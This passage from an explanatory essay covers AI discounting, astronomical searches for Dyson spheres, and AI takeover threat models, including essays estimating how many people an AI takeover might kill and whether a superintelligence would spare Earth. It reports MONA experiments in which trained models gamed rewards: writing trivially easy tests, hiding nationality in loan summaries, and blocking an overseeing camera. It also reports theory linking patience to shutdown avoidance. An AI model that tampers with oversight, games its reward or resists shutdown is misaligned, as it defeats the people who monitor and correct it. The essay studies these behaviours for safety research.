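| Until the main sequence ends, in about 5 billion years | about 8% | 0.04% |
| Until it becomes a white dwarf, in about 8 billion years | about half | about 0.3% |

An agent limited to fusion has good reason to act before the Sun becomes a red giant, but very little reason to act soon. Even an agent that can convert mass might want to act before then, because the dying Sun will blow nearly half of its mass into space, and the agent would have to gather that gas from a much larger volume.

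Nobody knows whether complete conversion is possible. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) describes one method, which is to feed matter into microscopic black holes, let them radiate its energy as heat, and run engines on the heat. The paper calls its estimates of how quickly and completely life could use mass as fuel "effectively pure guesses". *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* identifies the main difficulty as squeezing enough energy into a small enough space. It suggests using a spherical gamma-ray laser the size of a small asteroid, if such lasers can be built.

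A patient agent doesn't need to know the answer before it decides what to do. It could spend a million years trying to build such a converter while the Sun burned, and if it failed, it would have lost about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's fuel. If it used the sunlight to power the research, it would lose even less.

### Would a long-lived AI dim the Sun?

In a LessWrong post, SC2_Alexandros (2025) claims that conserving the Sun's hydrogen is a near-certain goal for any superintelligence that wants itself, or intelligent life, to last as long as possible. Such an AI would dim the Sun, which would freeze Earth. The AI would then have to move people into artificial habitats, replace them with descendants that use less energy, or reduce their numbers.

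LessWrong's moderators marked the post as not quite meeting the site's standard for new users, and it has several mistakes. It describes the cosmic background as slowly warming, when it is cooling. It applies the 3.5 power to the Sun, though it gives that rule for stars of about 2 to 20 solar masses. It claims that a yearly drift in values of 10⁻¹⁵ would add up to a complete change over a trillion years, when the total would be about 0.1%.

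The central idea is worth considering despite those errors. An AI that is limited to fusion, wants to last for trillions of years and expects to survive that long would have reason to save the Sun's hydrogen. But each of those conditions could fail. An AI that can convert mass to energy would gain little by stopping the Sun from burning its hydrogen, and one with a combined discount and hazard rate above a few parts in 100 billion would prefer to use the energy earlier.

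An AI that wants only to survive may not need the Sun. Harry estimates that the fuel in the solar system's giant planets could yield 4.9×10⁴⁰ joules. A machine that used a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could run on that energy for more than 10²⁴ years if its parts and fuel lasted. Such an AI might still want the Sun as a reserve, but out of a desire for ever more safety rather than a shortage of energy.

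The argument for getting rid of people is even weaker. SC2_Alexandros puts humanity's energy use at about 10¹³ watts and says that, over a cosmically significant time, this could amount to destroying the computing potential of whole star systems. At that rate, humanity would take a trillion years to use as much energy as the Sun gives off in ten days. An AI that valued human life would be wasting its effort if it got rid of people to save fuel.

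The post also predicts that the AI would act very early, while it still had a decisive advantage. That might be a reason to secure control early, but not to dim the Sun early, because the AI loses so little fuel in the first million years.

### Whether it would spare Earth's sunlight

An AI could darken Earth by surrounding the Sun with collectors, without taking the Sun apart. Earth intercepts about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by less than one part in two billion.

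In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so would require giving up very little. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's share.

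He also rejects the idea that people could trade for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both countries continue to exist. If the AI can produce more with Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange, it does better by taking the light.

His argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. He expects this partly because developers would replace an AI that was content with a single solar panel, and partly because even a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. He adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system wouldn't matter. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone alive.

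Critics mostly accept that an AI with no concern for people would take the Sun's light, but they doubt that its concern would be exactly zero. Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that an AI would gain a trillionth to a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. Very slight concern for people might outweigh so small a gain.

Ryan Greenblatt develops this reply in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the largest drawback for the AI of keeping people alive would be a delay to its industrial expansion, probably of less than a month. An AI might accept that delay because it cares slightly about people, or because someone else who cares about them, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, would reward it for doing so. He gives about a 70% chance that a small motive like this would exist and be enough. Even so, he guesses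 that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and has a 25% chance of causing extinction, partly because the takeover itself could be deadly.

A high discount rate could defeat this reply. Greenblatt says slight concern might not be enough if a month's delay seemed to the AI to cost much more than one part in a million. That happens at discount rates well above 12 in a million a year. At 1% a year, a month's delay costs about one part in 1,200, while at one in a billion it costs about one part in ten billion. (Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would usually have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.)

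A patient AI could lose little by sparing the whole Sun. The Sun is one of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way, so giving it up permanently would mean forgoing a smaller fraction of the galaxy's stars than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. One commenter on *on eating the sun* suggests that a swarm too small to notice from Earth could launch probes to neighbouring stars, with a delay of perhaps a few years. The commenter was writing about what people should do, and objected that dismantling the Sun would mean forcing out everyone who wanted to live on Earth. An AI that cared slightly about people would also have the option of leaving the Sun intact and launching probes from a small swarm.

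How much an AI must care about people to keep them alive also depends on what they need. In the discussion under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one commenter imagines an AI that would pay a dollar to keep someone alive, in an economy where air and a protected place to live cost far more. Another worries that an AI might care about a distorted version of humanity, which could be worse than indifference. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared slightly about people might keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

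A commenter also argued that an AI that expects to meet other AIs has reason to spare its creators, since killing them would make it look like an untrustworthy partner. Someone replied that other AIs might regard people as no more capable of making agreements than rocks, and so would not see killing them as breaking an agreement.

An AI that wanted to save the Sun's fuel could keep Earth alive with artificial sunlight. Harry proposes fusion reactors floating in the atmosphere of a giant planet, which would beam their power to lasers that shine on Earth in the colours of natural sunlight. He estimates that the giant planets hold enough fuel to replace all of Earth's current sunlight for about nine million billion years.

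## Experiments on AI systems: how trained models trade off present and future

How an AI would treat the Sun depends heavily on its discount rate, which training would strongly influence in a system that people build. Experiments on present systems give some evidence of how training does this. They are easy to misread because researchers use the word "horizon" for three things: how far ahead the training algorithm looks, how the trained system weighs present against future benefits, and how long a task it can complete.

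A system's effective horizon in training, the advice it gives about the future, and the length of the tasks it can complete can all differ. Suppose developers train a chatbot with a discount factor γ of 0.9999 per word, and it writes 50 words a second. Its effective horizon in training is 10,000 words, or about three minutes. The same chatbot may still advise a 25-year-old to save for retirement, because its training text contains a great deal of such advice. It may also be unable to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

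### From the training horizon to the model's own

A discount factor affects which behaviour the training algorithm strengthens, but it doesn't directly set the trained system's time preference. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a system trained to maximise only its next reward can still behave sensibly over longer periods. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

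A system may also come to care about what happens after its training ends. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actively punishes a system for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect how training adjusts the system. But training doesn't punish a longer-term goal that leads to good behaviour within the episode. Carlsmith adds that such a goal might earn more reward than a short-term one. For example, a system that wanted power after training might try especially hard to score well during it.

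Changing the training method can bring out behaviour that a short horizon had suppressed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it weren't there. For example, a recommendation system might be able to score better by changing what its users like, but never learn to do so. Population-based training, which trains many versions at once and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, can reveal such an incentive. It may copy a version that gives up some reward now for easier conditions later, even if that version's own learning rule ignores later rewards. Developers who set the discount factor γ to zero therefore can't assume that the trained system will be short-sighted.

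### What METR's horizons measure

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the time human experts typically need for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR times experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

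A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 16 hours, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't show that the model is patient, because the test never offers a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on making coffee in a real kitchen.

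METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could solve them at the same time. By that standard, building a trillion identical mirrors around the Sun might involve few long tasks even if it took many years, though designing the system that makes and steers the mirrors could involve very long ones.

Ability still affects which plans an agent should accept. A system that succeeds at each stage half the time will complete a ten-stage plan about once in a thousand attempts. Even a perfectly patient system should turn down most plans like that, so an experimenter who saw it take the quick reward could mistake a lack of skill for impatience.

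### Money now or more money later

Most experiments on time preference in language models use a choice taken from studies of people, between some money now and a larger sum later. Early experiments found extremely steep discounting. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that GPT's choices implied a discount rate of roughly 170% to 220% a year. At 200%, a dollar next year is worth 33 cents today. The rate was somewhat higher when the prompt was in a language whose grammar marks the future more strongly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

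Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at the shape of the discounting as well as its strength. They offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out how large the later sum had to be for the model to value the two options equally, then drew a discount curve from these amounts. For GPT-4o, a hyperbola fitted closely and an exponential fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. This result covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because they left out the rest.

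Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of a discount curve can't establish this on its own. A hyperbola with κ = 1 per month leaves less than 2% of a reward's value after five years, while an exponential rate of 1% a month leaves 55%. A hyperbolic shape does suggest that a model may abandon its own plans to wait.

More recent work has found models that are more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. The fitted values of κ were between 0.0016 and 0.0041, against about 0.013 for people. In the test's usual unit, per day, these values mean that a reward loses half its value after 8 to 21 months for the models and after 11 weeks for people. The studies used different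 models and questions, so their results don't establish a steady trend from impatience to patience.

*EconEvals* (2025) compared 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on the same questions. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-year offers ranged from $101 to $120. *EconEvals* asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repeats, and estimated the interest rate between 0% and 20% that best matched each model's answers. Newer models tended to be more consistent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was also more patient than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a lower implied rate.

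All these questions about money are imperfect tests of pure time preference, because a model's answers may also reflect opportunity cost (money can earn interest) and hazard (promises are sometimes broken). Both could be different for an agent that owns a star. A question about something the model can't invest, such as whether a user's headache should come today or next year, would remove the opportunity cost but not the hazard.

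Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, measured the patience implied by language models' advice on spending and investing. They asked about 1,000 people in the United States to write requests for this advice, simulated whole lifetimes in which people followed GPT-5.2's answers, and estimated the annual discount factor that best explained the resulting savings. The estimate was 1.034, which means valuing next year's consumption more than this year's. For Gemini 3 Flash it was 1.054, and for GPT-5.6 Terra 1.032.

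An agent with such a discount factor would give a benefit a century away 28 times the weight of one today, and with no final date, it might postpone everything forever. But the advice probably doesn't come from such a preference. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of assets, a common rule of thumb. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may also recommend high saving rates because people tend to save less than they intend. When they replaced the users' requests with a structured prompt that set out the person's finances in full, GPT-5.2's implied factor fell to 0.990, equivalent to an ordinary discount rate of about 1% a year.

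### How much the wording matters

Some details of wording make little difference. *EconEvals* tested six models with prompts that each gave the user one of 36 names. The names had no significant effect on the models' implied interest rates, and differences between the models accounted for 97.9% of the variation.

Prompts can make a large difference to how models trade off present and future rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models under prompts oriented toward the present and toward the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. This adaptability is useful in an assistant that serves both retired people and students, but it makes it hard to tell which preference is the model's own.

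A consistent chooser should pick a later reward more often as the reward gets larger and less often as the delay gets longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not follow this pattern, including several designed to reason before answering. Its results may differ so much from those of *EconEvals* because it included small models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, while *EconEvals* mostly tested large commercial systems.

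Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar divide when they added a deadline. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for someone who needed results within a stated time. If the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first. Only leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

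In the same small Qwen model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced choices about time to a group of layers in the upper half of the network. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity in those layers raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, but a stronger version of the pattern made the model's writing worse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned a model, training it further on a narrow objective, until its choices closely matched a level of risk aversion they had picked in advance.

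If fine-tuning can change time preferences as well as it changes risk preferences, developers could choose a system's discount rate, at least for the kinds of choices they test. The default patience of today's models would then be a weak guide to the patience of later ones.

### Waiting as an action

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tests whether an agent will wait, rather than how it answers questions about waiting. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. In each simulated minute, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose to wait or eat. Eating earned one point and ended the run, and waiting all 20 minutes earned two.

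Over 19,200 runs, 75.9% of agents waited to the end, and about 12.5% ate at the first opportunity. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times higher for an agent told it was a child than for one told it was an adult. Agents were also more likely to eat if they could see what others did. The same was true of agents that had to question themselves before each decision, which Manakina and colleagues had expected to help them wait. When the researchers removed both the age and the instructions about liking sweets, almost every agent waited.

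An agent would need very little patience to wait every time in this experiment. If it simply maximises discounted points, it should wait whenever its discount factor is above 0.966 per minute, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about half an hour. The minutes also passed only in the text of the prompt, and the agent gave up nothing by waiting except a chance to stop. The experiment may therefore have measured how well the model plays a character rather than how it values time.

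*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a model states in reply to general questions from the pattern of its choices in detailed situations. To look for a gap between the two in time preference, an experimenter could ask a model how much it values later results, then give it a limited computation budget and a task where spending early produces something at once but saving produces more at the end. A model that recommended patience might still spend the budget early.

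### Training for short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to stop systems from learning harmful multi-step plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to high reward later, so a system may learn to spend its early steps undermining whatever measures its later performance, and people may not notice.

MONA trains each action on its immediate reward alone, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a second reward based on how helpful the action looks for the future. The overseer must judge the action before seeing how it turns out. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be good.

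The MONA paper tested its method in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that even bad code could pass them. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

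In the loan setting, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

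The remaining setting varied how far ahead the agent planned. On a small grid, the agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Each box earned one point and each step subtracted 0.01. If the agent first pushed a box in front of the camera, it could put both boxes in the hole. Blocking the camera therefore took extra steps early on but earned an extra point later, enough to offset up to 100 steps. An agent that planned one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, pushed in one box as intended. At longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera. When the overseer's judgement was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons were still long enough for the task and too short for tampering.

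This is good evidence that a longer training horizon can cause an agent to adopt an unwanted multi-step plan, because little else changed between the runs. It is limited evidence about capable systems, since the grid was tiny and the agent found its strategy by calculating the value of every position, which is impossible in most real settings.

MONA can also make a system less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later called it brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because monitoring can still catch most of these systems' harmful plans.

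MONA also does not prevent harm that takes only a single step. This is a serious gap for an agent that can build self-copying probes, because one approved launch could start a million years of expansion. Approval has to stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the loan model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

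If an overseer approved a million-year project, much of the patience behind it would come from the overseer. The agent would take each step for its immediate reward, so a change of overseer could end the project.

### Patience, power and shutdown

The camera experiment measured tampering, not whether an agent gathers resources or avoids being switched off. The link between patience and avoiding shutdown comes mainly from theory. Krakovna and Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), concluded that as an agent's discount factor rises, more of the goals that fit its training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assumed that all those goals are equally likely, which Thorstad criticised, and that the new situation is cut off from everything the agent met in training. They hoped that later work would relax these assumptions.

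A direct test would train agents that differ only in their discount factors, put them in an unfamiliar setting, and count how many give up reward to stay switched on. Cullen and colleagues came fairly close to this with their grid-world agents, but those agents differed in whether they had preferences between longer and shorter games, not in how much they discounted.

Mazeika and colleagues measured attitudes to power and to having their values changed in many of the same language models whose discounting they studied. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed and more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. The models' moderate liking for other kinds of power showed no trend with size. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides how they discount, so the comparison can't show that patience caused either difference. Mazeika and colleagues add that their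 results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

### From five years to a million

The longest delay in the money questions was 50 years. Predicting what a model would do over a million years requires assuming that its discount curve keeps the same shape far beyond 50 years. The table compares two invented agents that both value a reward five years away half as much as the same reward now.

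| Delay | Weight under exponential discounting (13.9% a year) | Weight under hyperbolic discounting (κ = 0.2 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% | 83% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 0.0001% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | about 10⁻⁶⁰² | 0.05% |
| 1 million years | about 10⁻⁶⁰²⁰⁶ | 0.0005% |

Over the first five years, the weights the two agents give a reward never differ by more than five percentage points, but over cosmic time their choices differ greatly. If the hyperbolic agent could bind itself to its choice, it would wait 1.4 trillion years for the 10³⁰-fold gain that Sandberg and colleagues calculated, because it would still give the reward a weight of about 4×10⁻¹². The exponential agent would refuse to wait. An experiment with short delays can tell the two apart if its measurements are precise enough, as they were for GPT-4o, but it can't show that either curve continues for a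 million years.

Over such long periods, even a small change in an exponential discount rate has a large effect. If an experiment measured an annual rate of zero with an error of 0.1 percentage points, the agent's effective horizon could still be as short as 1,000 years, far too short for most of the projects in the earlier sections. The error would have to be more than ten million times smaller to show that an agent would accept the full wait for a colder universe.

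By Carlsmith's reasoning, no training run can directly penalise a system for ignoring effects in the year one million, because none lasts that long. Developers could simulate such a future, or reward patient answers to written questions about it, but the system's behaviour in a real case would still depend on how it generalised. A language model may give a thoughtful answer when asked whether it would leave a galaxy's fuel untouched for a trillion years, but it may be repeating the papers that proposed the idea.

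## Astronomical observation: whether anyone is visibly running such projects

Tests on AI models cover at most 50 years, and only in hypothetical scenarios. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so older civilisations, or machines they built, may already have had to choose between using energy and saving it. Sandberg and colleagues reckon that a billion-year head start would give a civilisation plenty of time to take over its local supercluster. If agents that powerful were common, and most used energy quickly or rebuilt their galaxies, astronomers might be able to see the results.

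A machine that runs on starlight eventually releases that energy as heat, so in 1960 Freeman Dyson proposed searching for the infrared glow of structures that civilisations might build around stars to collect their light. Astronomers call these structures Dyson spheres, even if they are swarms of separate collectors. Other projects would leave different signs, and some would leave hardly any.

| What the agent does | What astronomers might see |
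|---|---|
| Runs warm machines on much of a galaxy's starlight | dimmer starlight and a strong infrared glow |
| Saves matter for a colder era | fewer very massive stars, less gas escaping from galaxies |
| Moves galaxies to keep them together | enormous amounts of radiation, unusually massive clusters |
| Sends out small probes that use little energy | perhaps a few small objects in the Solar System |
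| Expands at nearly the speed of light | almost nothing until it arrives |

### Searches around single stars

In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched data from several surveys, including one by the infrared space telescope WISE, covering about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They found seven red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light. Between 7% and 17% of the stars' apparent output was infrared, as if partial Dyson spheres at 100 to 300 K surrounded them. In the third paper in the series, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the candidates' spectra. The stars looked like ordinary red dwarfs, without the signs of youth that usually accompany a dusty disk, so the extra infrared light remained unexplained.

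Distant galaxies now seem to explain the candidates' extra infrared light. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the two relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other, so a dusty galaxy behind a star can make the star seem to emit more infrared than it does. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. This suggests background galaxies, because red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves.

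In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe D and E, two candidates without radio sources. In both cases, a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star accounts for the infrared excess. A Dyson sphere of the right temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star.

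*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checks older images of nine candidates, including three found after the original seven. The table combines its results with those of the other follow-up work.

| Candidate | Evidence for a background object |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show a galaxy |
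| G | radio images show a galaxy with an active black hole |
| B, C | strong, from a radio source near B and an infrared companion near C |
| A | suggestive, from a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | marginal |
| I | none so far |

Candidate I is not much of an exception. The older images showed nothing wrong with D either, until Webb found the galaxy.

Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. They applied the odds of a chance alignment only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases within 3.25 arcseconds. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a background galaxy may be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. For all 5 million stars, the same odds give about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think that number is too high, because other checks would have removed many of the galaxies. But the search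 kept only seven of the 5 million stars, so even one-in-a-million coincidences could affect the result, and they think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

### Searches for whole galaxies of machines

A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would be much harder to explain as a chance alignment, but dust and active black holes also produce infrared light. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 objects that WISE could resolve and reported no galaxy in which machines could be reprocessing more than 85% of the starlight.

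Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated upper limits on the waste heat from machines in each of 19,617 nearby galaxies by assuming that machines produced all the infrared light at the relevant wavelengths. For machines at 300 K, the typical limit was 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could have machines that use an amount of starlight equal to 21% or more of such a galaxy's output.

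The data do not support a limit as low as 0.016%. Huang and colleagues calculated it from only the galaxies that are too faint in the infrared to hide such a project, which excluded any galaxy that contained one. Their numbers imply that about 5% of the sample is too bright to rule one out, though ordinary dust probably explains the brightness of most of those galaxies. They had also removed galaxies whose colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of machines could have similar colours.

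Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each one. Their model conserves energy, so machines that add infrared light must also dim the starlight that powers them. They tested the model by adding artificial signals to the real data. In elliptical galaxies, most of which have little dust, they could detect about half of the signals from machines using 4% to 5% of the starlight. In dusty spirals, the machines had to use about 20% to be detected as often.

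The light from all 129 galaxies can be explained without machines. From this, Curtis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain machines running at 300 K that use a quarter of the starlight. For machines that use 5%, the limit rises to 14.6%. These claims are weaker than those of Huang and colleagues but easier to defend.

Very large projects could still go undetected. In a galaxy like the Milky Way, 4% of the starlight is the output of more than a billion Suns. Brief projects are also hard to rule out. Every galaxy could have had a project that used a quarter of its light, but if each lasted 250 million years and started at a random time in the past 10 billion years, only 2.5% of galaxies would be running one at any moment.

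A patient agent might be especially hard to see. Curtis and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by the astronomer Brian Lacki that small, dim stars are the natural choice for a civilisation that wants a lasting supply of energy. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so enclosing the dim ones would change its appearance much less than enclosing the bright ones. Machines at 10 or 20 K, like Garrett's cold computers, would also glow at longer wavelengths than these searches cover. An earlier search by Lacki covered about three million galaxies and found none completely enclosed by machines running just above the temperature of the cosmic background, but it could not rule out partly enclosed galaxies.

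### How a dormant civilisation might give itself away

A civilisation that sleeps until the universe is colder gives off little heat. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it should still stop its resources from escaping, as long as doing so uses less than it saves. Their main prediction is that astronomers should find less matter leaking out of galaxies and clusters than expected from natural processes, or bound structures heavier than standard cosmology allows.

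As with the Sun, starlight is only a small loss to an agent that can convert mass to energy. Sandberg and colleagues say that if the loss were much larger, dormant civilisations would have put out or enclosed the stars, and observations rule that out on a large scale.

The formation of black holes is a larger loss for an agent that wants matter to build with. About 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars ends up in black holes, which form from very massive stars. A civilisation could prevent this by adding dust to gas clouds, so that they break up into smaller stars. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, this would take about three Earth masses of dust a year. Distant observers would find the dust hard to notice, but they could easily notice the resulting shortage of hot, blue-white stars.

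Galaxies also lose gas, stars and dark matter when they collide. To avoid a collision, a civilisation would have to change a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres a second. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that even an engine that turned mass into light would use up 3.5% of the galaxy's mass. If the engine used that mass over a billion years, it would shine as brightly as 500 trillion Suns.

The 3.5% figure appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own rocket formula gives less than 0.1% for these speeds. The manoeuvre would still be about 400 times as bright as the Milky Way, so it would be just as easy to detect. But the correction affects which agents would attempt it. Ordinary matter makes up less than 5% of a galaxy's mass, so at 3.5% the engine would consume most of it, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an agent interested only in ordinary matter would let the galaxies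 collide. At the lower figure, the engine would use about 2% of the ordinary matter, which such an agent might be willing to give up.

An agent that needs its matter in one place has an even stronger reason to move galaxies, because the expansion of space will eventually separate them. By the paper's estimate, a civilisation that spread at the speed of light and sent matter home could gather about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. This assumes it could use dark matter as fuel; with only ordinary matter, the gain would be about a hundredth as large. Either way, the civilisation would turn a large part of many galaxies into radiation.

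Astronomers have not noticed any such projects. Sandberg and colleagues infer that the surveyed universe contains no dormant civilisations that gather as much mass and energy as possible into one connected region. Any dormant civilisations that do exist either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or spread widely without needing to stay in contact.

This is good evidence against galaxy-moving projects already under way, because they would be very bright. It is weaker evidence against agents that plan to start later. Light from a galaxy a billion light-years away also shows only what was happening there a billion years ago. Nor does this evidence rule out a civilisation that works now but stores its waste heat, as Bennett and colleagues suggest, because infrared searches can't detect heat that doesn't escape.

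### Expansion that is cheap and hard to see

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that a rational civilisation would expand, but probably not in a way that waste-heat searches would detect. Once AI systems can run, repair and extend industry in space with little help, sending out backups takes very few resources. The backups might carry knowledge, genomes and the means to build more machines. They could stay dormant for long periods and use only small amounts of local material.

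A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 4.5×10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. One square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would gather that much in about nine hours. A civilisation could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, the probes could spread across the Milky Way in about 10 million years.

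Ivliev says that backups are rational if the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what would be lost, exceeds the value of the resources they use. This condition leaves out delay. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 400 years to reach the nearest star, so an agent with a discount rate of 1% a year would give a backup there about 2% of the weight of one it had today. The backup could still be worthwhile, because a probe takes so little energy. Quiet expansion therefore requires far less patience than rebuilding a star or sleeping for a trillion years.

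Ivliev thinks that if any old civilisations within range had reached this stage, at least one would have sent probes here. Nobody has found a probe, and his preferred explanation is that no civilisation within range got that far. Few people have looked, though, and a small, inactive object on the Moon or an asteroid would be easy to miss. He suggests searching those places and stable orbits, and admits that quiet expansion may be hard to distinguish from no expansion.

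He objects that theories in which advanced civilisations stay at home require nearly all of them to make the same choice. His own explanation has the same problem, because quiet expansion can explain an empty-looking sky only if nearly all expanding civilisations stay quiet. An agent that wants a backup can stop after a few small machines. But an agent with a linear goal has a use for every star it reaches, so it will eventually produce a great deal of heat unless it is also willing to wait.

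### What observers are able to see

Fast expansion is hard to see for a different reason. Light from an expanding civilisation arrives before its probes, but not by much if the probes are nearly as fast. If they start a billion light-years away and travel at half the speed of light, people here could watch for a billion years before they arrived. At 80% the warning would last 250 million years, and at 99% only about 10 million. (These figures ignore the expansion of space.)

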